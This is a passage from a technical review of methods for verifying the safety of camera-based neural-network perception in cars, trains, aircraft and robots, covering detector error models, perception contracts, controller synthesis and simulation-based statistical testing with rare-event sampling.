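The theorem requires the model of the car to include every movement the real car could make. Engineers have established ways of ensuring this, since the car's physics and the controller's code are known. The theorem also requires δ_s to be at least as large as the true variation of the detection rate within each bin. Cleaveland and colleagues don't prove that it is, but they say the assumption largely held in their case studies and leave studying it theoretically to future work.

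A detector could easily violate this assumption. Suppose a detector works well at most distances but has a blind spot between 20 and 22 metres, perhaps because the obstacle blends into a particular part of the background. A logistic curve in one variable can only rise or only fall, so it would miss the blind spot and give a small δ_s. With bins of 10 metres, the final interval could exclude the true rate at 21 metres however many images the engineers collected. Bins of 1 metre would reveal the problem, because two of them would have very low average rates. The abstract calls the models "provably conservative", but the proof depends on a property of the detector that somebody still has to establish.

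### A test in a driving simulator

Cleaveland and colleagues tested the method in the driving simulator CARLA with YOLO11, a later detector from the same family as YOLOv3. They first drove a car towards a parked red Toyota Prius 500 times at a constant 6 metres per second, starting about 210 metres away. These runs produced 181,000 camera frames labelled with the true distance.

They then switched on the braking system and did another 500 runs, starting at 20 metres per second and 50 metres from the Prius. The controller brakes lightly or fully, depending on the speed and the remaining distance, and does not brake at all when the detector misses the obstacle. A run counts as a crash if the car comes within 5 metres of the Prius. The car crashed in 330 of the 500 runs, or 66 per cent, which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 62 to 70 per cent for the true crash rate.

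They built four models of the detector from the 181,000 frames and varied the bin width in each.

| Model of the detector | Did the computed range include the observed safety rate? |
|---|---|
| Full method | At every bin width |
| Clopper-Pearson intervals without widening | Only with small bins |
| The logistic curve's own confidence interval | Not with small bins |
| Measured rates used as exact probabilities | Never |

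The last model follows Badithela and colleagues' method for the car at the crosswalk. It still produces a range, because the car's movement includes choices without probabilities, but the range was always in the wrong place. There were 181,000 frames, so a lack of data can't fully explain the error.

The model that relies on the logistic curve fails for a different reason. Its confidence interval covers uncertainty about which logistic curve fits best, but not the possibility that the detector doesn't follow a logistic curve. The model was nearly perfect for the synthetic detector, which follows a logistic curve exactly. Its failure with YOLO11 suggests that the real detection rate has a different shape, which is also a reason to be cautious about the assumption behind the widening. In the synthetic test, 70 per cent of the widening would have been enough.

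The experiment supports the claim that the method is conservative, but it covers only one obstacle and one starting speed. The frames within a run also resemble one another, so they contain less information than 181,000 independent images would. The braking system crashes two times out of three, far too often for an engineer to want to approve it. For a system that should fail once in a million approaches, widening each interval slightly could raise the computed risk far above the true risk. Cleaveland and colleagues describe their bounds as quite conservative for larger bins and name reducing this conservatism as the main task for future work.

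### How many images a railway would need

Testers can use the same statistics before a test to decide how many images to collect. *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Peleska, Brüning and colleagues, 2023) does this for a network that detects obstacles in front of unstaffed freight trains.

The required precision depends on the rest of the train. Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System for GoA 4*, propose a system of six camera-based detectors, arranged in three pairs. A pair reports an obstacle if either of its detectors does, and the train brakes unless all three pairs agree that the track is clear. An obstacle therefore goes unnoticed only if all six detectors miss it. They assume that each detector misses 4 per cent of obstacles, that the misses are independent,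 and that the train encounters an obstacle or poor visibility twice a day. The rate of undetected obstacles is then

(2/24) × 0.04⁶ = 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour,

well below the tolerable rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour.

Peleska and colleagues want to know the 4 per cent to within 0.001, with 99.9 per cent confidence. They need only an upper limit, because it does no harm if the network is better than the test suggests. If the network misses a proportion p̂ of n independent images of obstacles, the upper limit is approximately

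p̂ + 1/(2n) + z √( p̂(1 − p̂)/n ),

where z is 3.09 for 99.9 per cent confidence. Setting p̂ to 0.04 and the margin to 0.001 gives n = 367,702. Halving the margin would require about four times as many images.

The six-detector calculation needs far less precision than this. An error rate of 4.1 per cent instead of 4 would raise the hazard rate by 16 per cent, and the system would stay within the tolerable rate even if each detector missed 10 per cent of obstacles. The result depends much more on the assumption that the six detectors fail independently, which no test of a single network can confirm.

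Peleska and colleagues see the main difficulty in the independence of the images themselves. A person may choose ten types of obstacle that look quite different, but the network may process them in similar ways, so they may not amount to ten independent tests. They also argue that a black-box test can't show whether the images have exercised all the relevant parts of the network. Their preferred method looks inside it and groups images into classes. Two images belong to the same class if one can be changed gradually into the other without changing the network's answer along the way. The estimated error rate is then

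the total probability of all classes of missed obstacles + the probability of a class that nobody has discovered.

They assume that every image in an undiscovered class is a missed obstacle, which is the cautious choice.

They illustrate the method with invented numbers, because no collection of real railway obstacles was publicly available. The example has ten types of obstacle, with at most two on the track at once, which makes 55 combinations. Each combination has three classes of missed obstacles, or 165 in total, and there are another 165 classes of false alarms. If each of these two groups accounts for 2 per cent of images, a single class has a probability of 0.00012. On average, it takes 52,617 random images to find at least one from every class. In their simulations, 90,000 images were always enough.

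They therefore propose testing the network on five batches of 90,000 images and using the differences between the batches to calculate the upper limit. In the example, the average rate of missed obstacles is 0.020 and the upper limit at 99.9 per cent confidence is just under 0.021. These batches happen to differ only about half as much as we would expect from random samples of that size. With typical differences, the limit would be about 0.0215.

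The engineers can bound the probability of an image from an undiscovered class in the same way as for the zeros in TaxiNet's tables. If none of the 450,000 images falls outside the known classes, the probability that an image does so is at most 0.000015, with 99.9 per cent confidence. This is negligible next to 0.02. Testing this way takes about a fifth more images than the black-box test, but the engineers also learn whether they have overlooked a type of error.

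Looking inside the network doesn't remove the need for representative test images, however. The black-box limit would be valid for any network if the images were a random sample of what trains encounter. Without such a sample, the class probabilities are wrong too. For example, a test set with one fallen tree for every hundred parked cars could include all 330 classes and still give the wrong error rate for a line through a forest.

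## Turning a system safety target into a requirement on the network

The methods so far compute the risk of the whole system from the network's error rates. Engineers designing a system need to do the reverse, starting from the risk the system is allowed and calculating how low the network's error rates must be in each state.

Regulators and standards bodies set the system safety target. For large civil aircraft, a catastrophic failure condition must have an average probability of about 10⁻⁹ per flight hour or less. European railway standards give each safety function a tolerable hazard rate, which is between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ per hour for the most critical functions. These figures apply to complete functions, not to a neural network inside one. In its 2024 guidance on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks developers to define the operating conditions, show that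 their data represent those conditions, and estimate how well the trained network will perform on new data. Developers still have to work out the network error rate that their system can tolerate.

### From a rate per hour to a miss rate per frame

An hourly target first has to be converted into a target per encounter. Gleirscher and colleagues consider a freight train that has two encounters a day and a tolerable failure rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour. The train may therefore fail in at most 10⁻⁷ / (2/24) of its encounters, or about 1.2 in a million.

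Suppose the braking car has a similar target of one failure in a million encounters. With three independent frames and a miss rate of m per frame, the target requires m³ ≤ 10⁻⁶, so m can be at most 0.01. Other designs with the same target allow very different miss rates.

| Condition for braking | Highest permitted miss rate per frame |
|---|---|
| One detection in two frames | 0.001 |
| One detection in three frames | 0.01 |
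| One detection in five frames | 0.063 |
| Two detections in three frames | 0.00057 |

Even for a single design, different combinations of miss rates can meet the target. If the three frames come from different distances, only the product of their miss rates matters. Rates of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 are as acceptable as 0.01 for every frame, so engineers can allow more misses far away, where obstacles are harder to see.

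A requirement on the network also takes far fewer tests to check than the system target. If a detector finds the obstacle in each of 300 independent test images, its miss rate is below 0.01 with 95 per cent confidence. Showing directly that the car fails at most once in a million encounters would take about three million encounters without a failure. This reduction depends on the assumption that misses in successive frames are independent. If the network always missed an obstacle in all three frames or in none, its miss rate would also have to be at most one in a million.

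For the braking car, one line of algebra turns the system safety target into a requirement on the network. A vehicle that steers continuously can reach an unsafe state in many ways, so finding the requirement takes a more systematic method.

### Deriving the requirement without the network

Păsăreanu and colleagues compute a requirement on TaxiNet from models of the controller and the aircraft alone. These models are labelled transition systems, which consist of states and named steps between them, with no probabilities. The algorithm works as follows:

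1. Combine the controller with the aircraft, allow any estimate at any time, and mark every state that breaks a safety rule as an error.
2. Hide everything except the true states and the estimates, which are all that the two halves of the system exchange.
3. Merge the states that the same visible sequence could lead to. If one of them is an error, treat the merged state as an error.
4. Add a state that allows anything, for sequences that the controller and aircraft can never produce.
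5. Delete the error state and every step that leads to it.

What remains is the weakest assumption, which permits exactly the sequences of estimates that keep the modelled aircraft safe, whichever network produces them. A second algorithm uses the version that includes the true states to extract a local requirement for each true state. Developers can test these requirements on single labelled images.

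There are nine possible estimates, one for each combination of three positions and three headings. Each of the controller's three commands results from three of these estimates. The aircraft starts on the centre line, heading straight, and can reach seven true states.

| True state | Safe commands | Safe estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Centre, straight | Any | 9 of 9 |
| Centre, heading left | Go straight, turn right | 6 of 9 |
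| Centre, heading right | Go straight, turn left | 6 of 9 |
| Left, straight | Go straight, turn right | 6 of 9 |
| Right, straight | Go straight, turn left | 6 of 9 |
| Left, heading left | Turn right | 3 of 9 |
| Right, heading right | Turn left | 3 of 9 |

In the last row, the safe estimates are "right, heading right", "right, straight" and "centre, heading right". Two of these are wrong but harmless, because the controller still turns left. This makes the requirement easier to meet than ordinary accuracy. TaxiNet recognises a right heading in only 51.6 per cent of images, but the published error tables imply that it meets the local requirement in this state about 74 per cent of the time. Because it fails the other 26 per cent of the time, the proof of safety doesn't apply to TaxiNet.

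When the aircraft is centred and straight, the local requirement does not restrict the network, because no single command can cause a violation from there. Yet the two-step calculation for TaxiNet showed that halving the rate of wrong turns from this state would halve the risk. A worst-case requirement restricts only the last mistake before a violation, so it gives developers no reason to reduce the earlier mistakes that bring the aircraft close to violation.

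### A monitor that counts commands

Nobody can prove that TaxiNet meets the weakest assumption, because the proof would need a model of the camera and the weather. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore also use the assumption as a run-time monitor that stops the system before an unsafe command. The monitor has no access to the true state, so they generate a version of the assumption that refers only to the estimates.

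Estimates alone can guarantee safety, even though any of them may be wrong, because the model has a known starting state and each command has one definite effect. The monitor can work out the controller's commands from the estimates, and the aircraft's position from the commands. The monitor has seven states, one for each true state that the aircraft can reach. In effect, it tracks the aircraft by dead reckoning and does not use the estimates as measurements of position.

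The guarantee therefore depends on how accurately the model describes the aircraft. A real aircraft does not move exactly one position to the side at each turn, and a gust of wind or a slightly crooked start would put it somewhere the monitor does not account for. An engineer could allow for this by giving each command several possible outcomes, but the monitor would then have to reject more sequences.

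Păsăreanu and colleagues used PRISM to confirm that the monitored system never breaks either rule in the model. They also computed how often the monitor would intervene, using error rates measured on Boeing's images. Over longer runs, the probability of an intervention approaches 1, although it rises much more slowly for a more accurate network. The monitor intervenes exactly when the next command would cause a violation, so it turns each modelled accident into an aborted run. For the three-position model, the probabilities from the two-step calculation imply that the monitor would abort nearly 8 per cent of runs within two steps. No airport could operate with that rate, so the system needs a more accurate network even when the monitor keeps it safe.

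The computation scales well for this problem. With 101 positions, TaxiNet has 303 possible outputs, and the combined model of controller and aircraft has 92,709 states. The algorithm produced an assumption with 301 states in 82 seconds.

### Perception contracts

A perception contract works with continuous positions and headings, so it needs no bins. It is a map M that gives, for each true state s, a set M(s) of estimates that the network may produce there. Hsieh, Li and colleagues, in *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions*, built an early form from the safety requirement, data and an analysis of the software that uses the estimates. In the definition that Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, use, a contract has to satisfy two conditions:

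- Conformance: in every state and environment that the contract covers, the network's estimate lies in M(s).
- Correctness: the system stays safe if the controller receives arbitrary estimates from M(s) instead of the network's.

A large set makes conformance easy and correctness hard, and a small set does the opposite.

For example, suppose a simplified aircraft is s metres to the right of the centre line, and at each step its controller moves it left by half the estimated distance. Its next position is s − s_est/2. To stay within 8 metres of the line, it needs

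2s − 16 ≤ s_est ≤ 2s + 16.

On the centre line, any estimate between −16 and 16 metres is safe. At the right-hand edge, where s = 8, the safe range is 0 to 32 metres, so the network may greatly overestimate the distance but must not place the aircraft to the left of the line. If every estimate is within the safe range for the aircraft's position, the aircraft never leaves the taxiway, however long it taxis. A single error limit for all positions would have to be 8 metres in either direction, which would rule out many safe estimates.

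*Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems* (Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues, 2023) constructed contracts for an electric vehicle that tracks a lane and a farm robot that follows crop rows. According to Mitra and colleagues, the method requires correctness and, within that constraint, searches for the contract that agrees with as much of the data as possible. The contracts also agreed well with test images from later runs of the two systems.

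### Fitting a contract to a landing system

Li and colleagues apply the method to an automated landing system they developed with industry partners. Neural networks and conventional image processing estimate the aircraft's position and orientation from camera images, and the controller guides the aircraft down a 3-degree slope from 2,300 metres away. Light matters a great deal because a low sun can dazzle the camera.

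They represent M(s) as a ball, with a centre and a radius that both depend on the true state. The engineer chooses the proportion of estimates that should lie inside the ball, a margin ε and a permitted probability of error δ. The algorithm then draws

n = ln(1/δ) / (2ε²)

samples of states and environments. It fits a curve through the estimates to get the centre, and chooses the radius so that the required proportion of samples, plus ε, lies inside. For a proportion of 95 per cent, a margin of 0.01 and 99.9 per cent confidence, it needs 34,539 samples and fits the radius to include 96 per cent of them.

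This confidence level is somewhat too high. The formula comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which applies to a contract chosen before anyone draws the samples, but the algorithm fits the contract to the same samples it uses to check it. Checking the contract on a second, independent set of samples would solve the problem.

A contract fitted this way also doesn't fully satisfy the theorem, because the proof that the aircraft lands safely requires every estimate to lie in M(s), and the fitted contract allows 5 per cent to fall outside. That 5 per cent is an average over all states and environments, so the estimates outside M(s) could all occur just above the runway. If the errors were independent, a landing with 100 images would almost certainly include at least one estimate outside M(s).

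The second half of the method adjusts the range of environments, starting with a wide range of lighting conditions. The algorithm fits a contract for that range and uses reachability analysis to check whether the aircraft stays within its limits. If the check fails, the algorithm narrows the range and tries again. Under an assumption about how the fitted contracts converge, it ends with either a range of conditions in which the contract is correct or a counterexample. For the landing system, it found safe combinations of ambient light and sun angle, as well as counterexamples. Engineers can therefore use a contract to decide when not to use the system, even if they can't improve the network. Li, Ji and colleagues later extended the method to prove that the aircraft's motion is stable, which is a stronger requirement than staying within limits.

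A perception contract can't directly serve as a monitor, because checking whether an estimate lies in M(s) requires the true state. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) computes all the true states for which the contract permits the current estimate, then uses a measure of risk to correct the estimate. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (2023) instead learns a map from each estimate to its possible error, so that the controller can compensate.

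### What happens after a broken contract

Assumption generation and perception contracts both produce worst-case requirements. For the braking car, one would be that the network never misses an obstacle three frames in a row. If the network meets this requirement, the car is perfectly safe in the model, with no assumptions about independence or how often obstacles appear. But if the network breaks it even once in a billion encounters, the guarantee no longer holds, and the analysis doesn't show how much risk remains.

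A probabilistic requirement that the network miss at most 1 per cent of frames allows for occasional errors. If the true rate turns out to be 2 per cent, the risk rises from one in a million to eight in a million, which is bad but can still be calculated. The drawback is that the result now depends on measured error rates and on how errors in different frames are related. For a camera network that already makes errors in testing, the probabilistic requirement is usually the only one that could be met.

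### Dividing one contract by another

*Early Design Exploration of Aerospace Systems Using Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2024) likens a contract, which pairs assumptions with guarantees, to a component's datasheet. If engineers have a contract for the whole system and one for the controller, they can compute what the missing component has to guarantee, using an operation called the quotient.

*Pacti* (Incer, Badithela and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool that computes the quotient. In one example, the system receives an input i of at most 1 and must produce an output of at most 2i + 1. An existing part turns i into an intermediate value o of at most 2i. The quotient gives a contract for the missing part: if o is at most 2, the output must be at most o + 1, so the part's builder doesn't need to know anything about i.

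Their perception example uses the car at the crosswalk, with separate rules for a pedestrian, another object and an empty crosswalk. Mitra and colleagues note that a guarantee without exceptions may be too strict in practice. Pacti lets the engineer set a minimum probability of satisfying each rule instead. For the pedestrian rule, Incer and colleagues chose a minimum of 0.99(1 − 0.1d), where d is the distance to the crosswalk and ranges from 1 to 10.

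To get a contract for the controller, they fix the rate at which the detector recognises pedestrians, vary its other errors, and compute the probability that the car obeys the rule from a Markov chain. A straight line below the computed points gives the guarantee

P ≥ 1.58 × TP − 0.622,

where TP is the detection rate and must be at least 0.6. Combining this with the system contract gives TP ≥ 1.02 − 0.063d.

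| Distance | Minimum probability of obeying the rule | Required detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.891 | 0.957 |
| 3 | 0.693 | 0.831 |
| 5 | 0.495 | 0.705 |
| 7 | 0.297 | 0.600 |

Developers can compare the last column directly with a confusion matrix. YOLOv3 would fail because it detected a pedestrian in only 27 per cent of the frames that contained one nearby.

The minimum probabilities are far too low for a real car, and Pacti's contract could not support a realistic target. Even for a perfect detector (TP = 1), the straight line guarantees only 0.958. A target of 0.99 would require a detection rate of 1.02, which is above the maximum of 1. This limit comes from the straight line, not the car, but Pacti currently accepts only linear inequalities. Engineers could follow the true curve more closely by using a separate line for each narrow range of detection rates. The line is also based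 on a sample of detection rates, so there is no proof that it stays below the curve between them.

### Keeping the network and changing the controller

Sometimes the network is already trained and can't easily be improved. *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems With Deep-Learning Perception Components* (Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues, 2024) introduces DeepDECS, which searches for a controller that meets the safety target despite the network's known errors.

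The main example is a robot that travels between waypoints and may meet another moving agent. A network predicts whether the two are on a collision course, and the controller decides whether to proceed or wait and check again. The robot has to avoid a collision with probability at least 0.9 while taking as little time as possible.

DeepDECS first measures the network's errors separately for trustworthy and doubtful predictions. One way to separate them is to check whether the network's confidence, after calibration, is at least 0.8. Another is to prove that the prediction is locally robust. Both checks are fast enough to run on the robot. A black-box version without either check is possible too. Calinescu and colleagues give these counts for the confidence check:

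| True situation | Confidence check | Predicted collision | Predicted no collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision course | Passed | 2,302 | 180 |
| Collision course | Failed | 2,786 | 353 |
| No collision course | Passed | 1,266 | 25,095 |
| No collision course | Failed | 8,447 | 8,571 |

If there is no danger and the check fails, the network is right only half the time. DeepDECS adds these error rates to a Markov chain model of the robot, leaving the controller's decisions as unknown parameters. It then searches for parameter values that meet the target and give the best compromises between safety and speed.

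The effect of the confidence check is easy to calculate. At each check, the other agent is present with probability 0.8, and on a collision course in a quarter of those cases. Let u be the probability that the robot proceeds when it is on a collision course, and v the probability that it proceeds when the other agent is present but harmless. A check then ends in a collision with probability 0.2u and in a safe journey with probability 0.2 + 0.6v. Otherwise the robot waits and tries again. The overall risk is therefore

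0.2u / (0.2u + 0.2 + 0.6v).

| When the robot proceeds | u | v | Collision risk | Average waiting time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 1 | 1 | 20% | 0 |
| After any "no collision" | 0.095 | 0.776 | 2.8% | 2.3 |
| Only after a "no collision" that passed the check | 0.032 | 0.579 | 1.2% | 4.0 |

The journey itself takes about 10 time units, so the robot can more than halve its collision risk by waiting 1.7 units longer on average. The network is the same in all three rows. However, the formula treats each new check as independent, and a network that is wrong about an approaching agent once may well be wrong again five time units later. The target of 0.9 also applies to a single stretch between waypoints, so on a route with ten stretches it would permit a collision on about two journeys in three.

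An automatic search for a controller will also exploit any mistake in the model. *Online Controller Synthesis for Robot Collision Avoidance* (Fan and Lin, 2025) uses the same robot with a network that misses 10 of 210 collisions and raises a false alarm in 290 of 2,290 other cases. The formula gives a 98.7 per cent chance of avoiding a collision, but the paper reports 93.51 per cent. The model produces exactly that figure if it also counts a collision whenever the robot waits for an approaching agent and finds at the next check that the agent has gone. The model seems to keep the label "on collision course" by mistake after the agent has left. These extra collisions account for about four fifths of the computed risk. With the same mistake, the two careful controllers in the table would have risks of 8.1 and 8.2 per cent, and the safer one would appear slightly worse.

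### How much the extra checks help

Calinescu and colleagues varied each controller parameter from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and analysed every combination with PRISM, which took less than an hour on a laptop. Adding either check gave clearly better compromises between safety and speed than using the network's predictions alone, and adding both gave a small further improvement. They also proved that an additional check can never make the best available controller worse, since the controller can ignore it. Even a check that is usually wrong can help, because the controller can use the measured rates to do the opposite of what the check indicates.

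Another theorem in the same paper shows that any result a controller can achieve with an imperfect network is also achievable with perfect perception. Engineers can use this before training a network. If the target is out of reach with perfect perception, they have to change the vehicle or the target.

Their second system monitors the driver of a partly automated car, who must be ready to take over. A network classifies the driver as attentive, semi-attentive or inattentive, and the controller chooses among visual, acoustic and haptic alerts. The requirements limit the risk and the nuisance to the driver over a 45-minute trip. When Calinescu and colleagues designed controllers as if the network were always right, none met both limits. DeepDECS used a genetic algorithm to find controllers that met both in a five-hour search.

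All of these guarantees hold only if the test data represent the system's operating conditions. Fan and Lin add a monitor that looks for a drop in accuracy. If it finds one, it retrains the network, measures the network's errors again and computes a new controller, while a second copy of the network keeps the robot running.

### Combining probabilistic guarantees

A real vehicle contains several uncertain components, and a single Markov model of all of them quickly becomes too large. Engineers would prefer to check each component separately and combine the results. *Compositional Reasoning for Probabilistic Automata with Uncertainty* (Mertens, Quatmann and Katoen, 2026) proves rules for combining results this way when the probabilities themselves are uncertain. Probabilistic automata are MDPs that can run side by side and synchronise on shared events.

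Their introductory example is a message that passes from a sender through a channel to a receiver. Three separate checks establish that:

- the sender has a collision with probability below 0.1;
- if that is so, the channel broadcasts the message with probability at least 0.8;
- if that is so, the receiver gets the message with probability at least 0.7.

The rule then guarantees that the complete system delivers the message with probability at least 0.7, so nobody has to build the combined model. In a vehicle, the same reasoning could connect a camera network's detection rate to a braking decision and then to a safe stop.

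The perception loop is harder because the images the network receives depend on the vehicle's position, which depends on the network's earlier estimates. Mertens and colleagues also prove a circular rule for two components that rely on each other. One component must establish an initial guarantee by itself, so that the proof doesn't depend on its own conclusion.

Separate checks can lose some precision. In one example, the rule proves the requirement for every value of a parameter p up to 0.1, but an analysis of the combined model shows that it holds up to at least 1/9. A network close to the limit could fail because of such a gap.

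The right rule also depends on the kind of uncertainty. If a miss rate is unknown but fixed, the engineer can model it as a single parameter, as in FACT. Mertens and colleagues prove their rules for this case, but checking all values of the parameters is much harder than checking a model with known probabilities. They also give a rule for showing that the system's risk always rises with a given parameter. If the risk always rises with the miss rate, the engineer only has to check the highest miss rate consistent with the test data.

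For intervals, the rules work if the true probability may change from one step to the next depending on what has happened so far. They don't apply directly if each probability is fixed somewhere in its interval, which is the natural description of a trained network under constant conditions. An engineer can still use the rules by letting the probabilities vary, since that model includes the constant case, and accept the usual extra pessimism of intervals.

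## Testing the whole system in simulation

Error tables and contracts both replace the network in the analysis. An engineer can instead keep the real network, connect it to a simulator that renders what the camera would see, run the complete virtual vehicle many times and count how often it breaks a safety rule. This is called statistical model checking. The engineer only has to sample independent runs from a fixed probability distribution and decide whether the vehicle broke the rule in each one. The method needs no bins, error table or simplified model of how the vehicle moves.

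### How many runs it takes

If k of n runs fail, the estimated failure probability is k/n. Hoeffding's inequality gives the number of runs needed, by the same formula as SAVER's first method. For a margin of error of 0.01 and 95 per cent confidence, it is ln(2/0.05) / (2 × 0.01²), or about 18,400. This number does not depend on the size of the network or the length of the journey, although longer journeys take more computing time.

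A margin of 0.01 is too coarse for a safe vehicle, because it can't separate one failure in a million from one in 200. Narrowing the margin to one in a million would take 1.8 trillion runs. Showing only that the failure rate lies below a limit takes far fewer. If no run fails, dividing 3 by the number of runs gives an approximate upper limit on the rate with 95 per cent confidence, so about three million runs without a failure put it below one in a million. A single failure would raise the number of runs needed to 4.7 million. *Probabilistic Verification of Black-Box Systems* (Blohm, 2025) sets out the general pattern. The number of runs needed to estimate a probability to within ε grows with 1/ε², but the number needed to show that a failure is rarer than ε grows only with 1/ε, provided that no run fails.

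Three million runs of one minute each would take one computer 5.7 years, or a thousand computers two days. A large company could do that once, but probably not after every change to the software.

An engineer who uses an ordinary confidence interval also has to fix the number of runs in advance, because stopping as soon as the interval looks good enough would invalidate its confidence level. Sequential tests allow early stopping by a stricter rule. For example, the sequential probability ratio test can decide between failure rates of 1 and 2 per cent. It starts with a ratio of 1, doubles it after every failure and multiplies it by 0.98/0.99 after every success. Testing ends when the ratio crosses one of two thresholds that the engineer chose beforehand.

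All of these results hold only with a stated confidence. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) argues that engineers can't expect more, because environments are too uncertain for anyone to guarantee the complete absence of failures. It proposes a statistical guarantee that the error is at most ε with confidence above 1 − δ, for small ε and δ. It also recommends that engineers analyse and test the whole system first and its learned components second.

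### Searching for failures

If the only aim is to find a failure, random runs are inefficient. A search algorithm can use how close each run came to an accident to choose the next scenario. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) applies two such methods, adaptive stress testing and diffusion-based failure sampling, to a commercial self-driving truck system, and reports that both found failures where ordinary random testing found none. The researchers then looked for patterns of sensor noise that many of the failures shared, which gives engineers a type of fault to repair instead of a list of crashes.

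Like the search that Dreossi and colleagues ran on a braking system, these methods give no failure rate, because they deliberately choose dangerous scenarios. Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, say it is trivial to show that failures exist in a system that drives in a city. Counting the failures doesn't measure safety well either, because many scenarios may be nearly the same. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes a set of test scenarios of which only 4 were distinct. The other 48 differed from them only in objects that didn't affect how the vehicle should drive.

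### Sampling rare events

Importance sampling makes failures more common in simulation, then gives each one less weight to correct for this. The braking car with a miss rate of 0.1 in each of three frames fails once in 1,000 approaches. If we simulate it with the miss rate raised to 0.5, it fails in one run out of eight. Failures are then 5³ = 125 times as common as in reality, so we count each one as 1/125 of a failure. The estimate is still correct on average, because 1/8 × 1/125 = 0.001. Reaching a typical error of 10 per cent now takes about 700 runs instead of 100,000.

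Nobody can set the miss rate of a real network this way, so the sampler has to change the scenarios instead, for example by making fog more common. These changes may be poorly chosen. If the network fails most often in low sun and the altered distribution rarely includes it, the estimate can look precise but be much too low.

Subset simulation, also known as multilevel splitting, estimates the probability of failure in stages. For a car approaching an obstacle, the probability of a collision is the probability that the gap falls below 5 metres, times the probability that it then falls below 2 metres, times the probability that the car then hits the obstacle. If each of these is 1 in 100, the product is one in a million, but each factor is easy to estimate. At every stage, the sampler generates new scenarios by slightly altering the ones that came closest to failure. Practitioners quoted in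 *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of how industry tests self-driving systems, already use similar techniques, but see the large number of quantities that can vary in a scenario as a key limitation.

Neural bridge sampling refines the staged approach. Let X be a random scenario and f(X) a safety score, with a failure whenever f(X) ≤ γ. Sinha and colleagues estimate the probability of failure as follows:

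1. Draw N scenarios from the realistic distribution and run them.
2. Give each failing scenario a weight of 1 and each safe one a weight of exp(−β(f(x) − γ)), then resample according to these weights. A larger β favours scenarios closer to failure.
3. Alter each scenario in small steps that tend to lower its score but keep it plausible under the realistic distribution.
4. Estimate how much the total weight has shrunk since the previous stage. A neural network reshapes the two sets of samples so that they overlap more, which makes this estimate more accurate.
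5. Increase β and repeat until a set share of the scenarios fail. Multiply that share by all the ratios from step 4.

The tester needs the scores but not the network's weights. A company could therefore keep its model secret, as O'Kelly pointed out to VentureBeat.

Sinha and colleagues gave each method the same number of simulator queries, between 50,000 and 100,000. The last three columns show the relative mean-square error. A value of 0.01 means a typical error of 10 per cent, and a value of 1 means an error as large as the probability being estimated.

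| System | Failure probability | Plain sampling | Multilevel splitting | Neural bridge sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | 0.000016 | 0.24 | 0.54 | 0.09 |
| Landing rocket | 0.000023 | 1.10 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Racing car, first network | 0.000025 | 1.09 | 1.02 | 0.23 |
| Racing car, second network | 0.0000095 | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.12 |

To match neural bridge sampling, plain sampling would need over a hundred times as many runs for the rocket, but only five to eight times as many for the two racing cars, which steer by images. Step 3 works best when the simulator can calculate how the score responds to a small change in the scenario. The racing game's rendering engine doesn't easily allow this calculation, so the researchers had to fit an approximation, which probably explains part of the difference. Simulators for other camera-guided vehicles may well have the same problem.

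The two racing networks have almost identical average scores, 903 and 899, but the first fails badly more than twice as often as the second. The mountain car is a toy vehicle that has to climb a hill. Other researchers had formally verified its network for a range of starting positions, always from rest, but adding a tiny random starting speed produced 16 failures in a million.

In theory, the error of neural bridge sampling shrinks in proportion to 1/N, and the number of stages grows only with the logarithm of 1/p, where p is the failure probability. These results hold in the limit of many samples and many steps per stage, so they don't give a strict upper limit on p after a particular test, whereas three million runs without a failure do. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes an importance-sampling estimator with a guarantee for a finite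 number of samples.

### One set of runs for many rules

The calculation for three million runs assumes that the engineer chose the safety rule before seeing the results. An engineer who tries thousands of rules on the same runs will probably find some that held by luck.

Blohm's method gives a number of runs that is valid for a whole class of rules at once. It depends on the class's Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension d, a measure of flexibility. This is the size of the largest set of runs that the class can split in every possible way, so that for each subset some rule in the class holds for exactly those runs. Leaving out a negligible term, the requirement is

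n ≥ 2/(ε ln 2) × ( ln(1/δ) + d ln(2n) ),

which a computer solves for n. With confidence 1 − δ, these runs will then contain at least one violation of every rule in the class that the system breaks with probability ε or more. Any rule that survives all the runs therefore has a violation probability below ε, however the engineer came to pick it.

Blohm tested this on a network that balances a pole on a moving cart, with ε and δ both set to 0.01. With those values, a single rule fixed in advance would need 459 runs.

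| Class of rules | VC dimension | Runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| The pole's angle and the cart's position stay within two limits | 2 | 6,824 |
| Whenever either leaves one pair of limits, both soon return within another pair | at most 247 | 1,038,007 |

At 50 runs per second, the first class takes about two minutes and the second just under six hours. We can cover every pair of limits in the first class with fewer runs, about 1,060, by applying the ordinary calculation to each limit separately with half the permitted error. Blohm's formula is more useful for the second class, where five adjustable numbers interact and no such shortcut is obvious.

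To check the rules, Blohm made the controller act at random with slowly increasing probability. In 20 trials, none of the five rules taken from the earlier runs raised an alarm while the controller was still behaving normally. Four of the five gave a warning before the first real failure in at least 18 trials.

If even one run breaks a rule, the method gives no guarantee for that rule. The method also requires the measured quantities to change only a limited number of times per run, a condition that simulators with fixed time steps normally meet. Without this limit, some short rules with adjustable time limits have an infinite VC dimension, and no number of runs would be enough.

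### Describing the scenes

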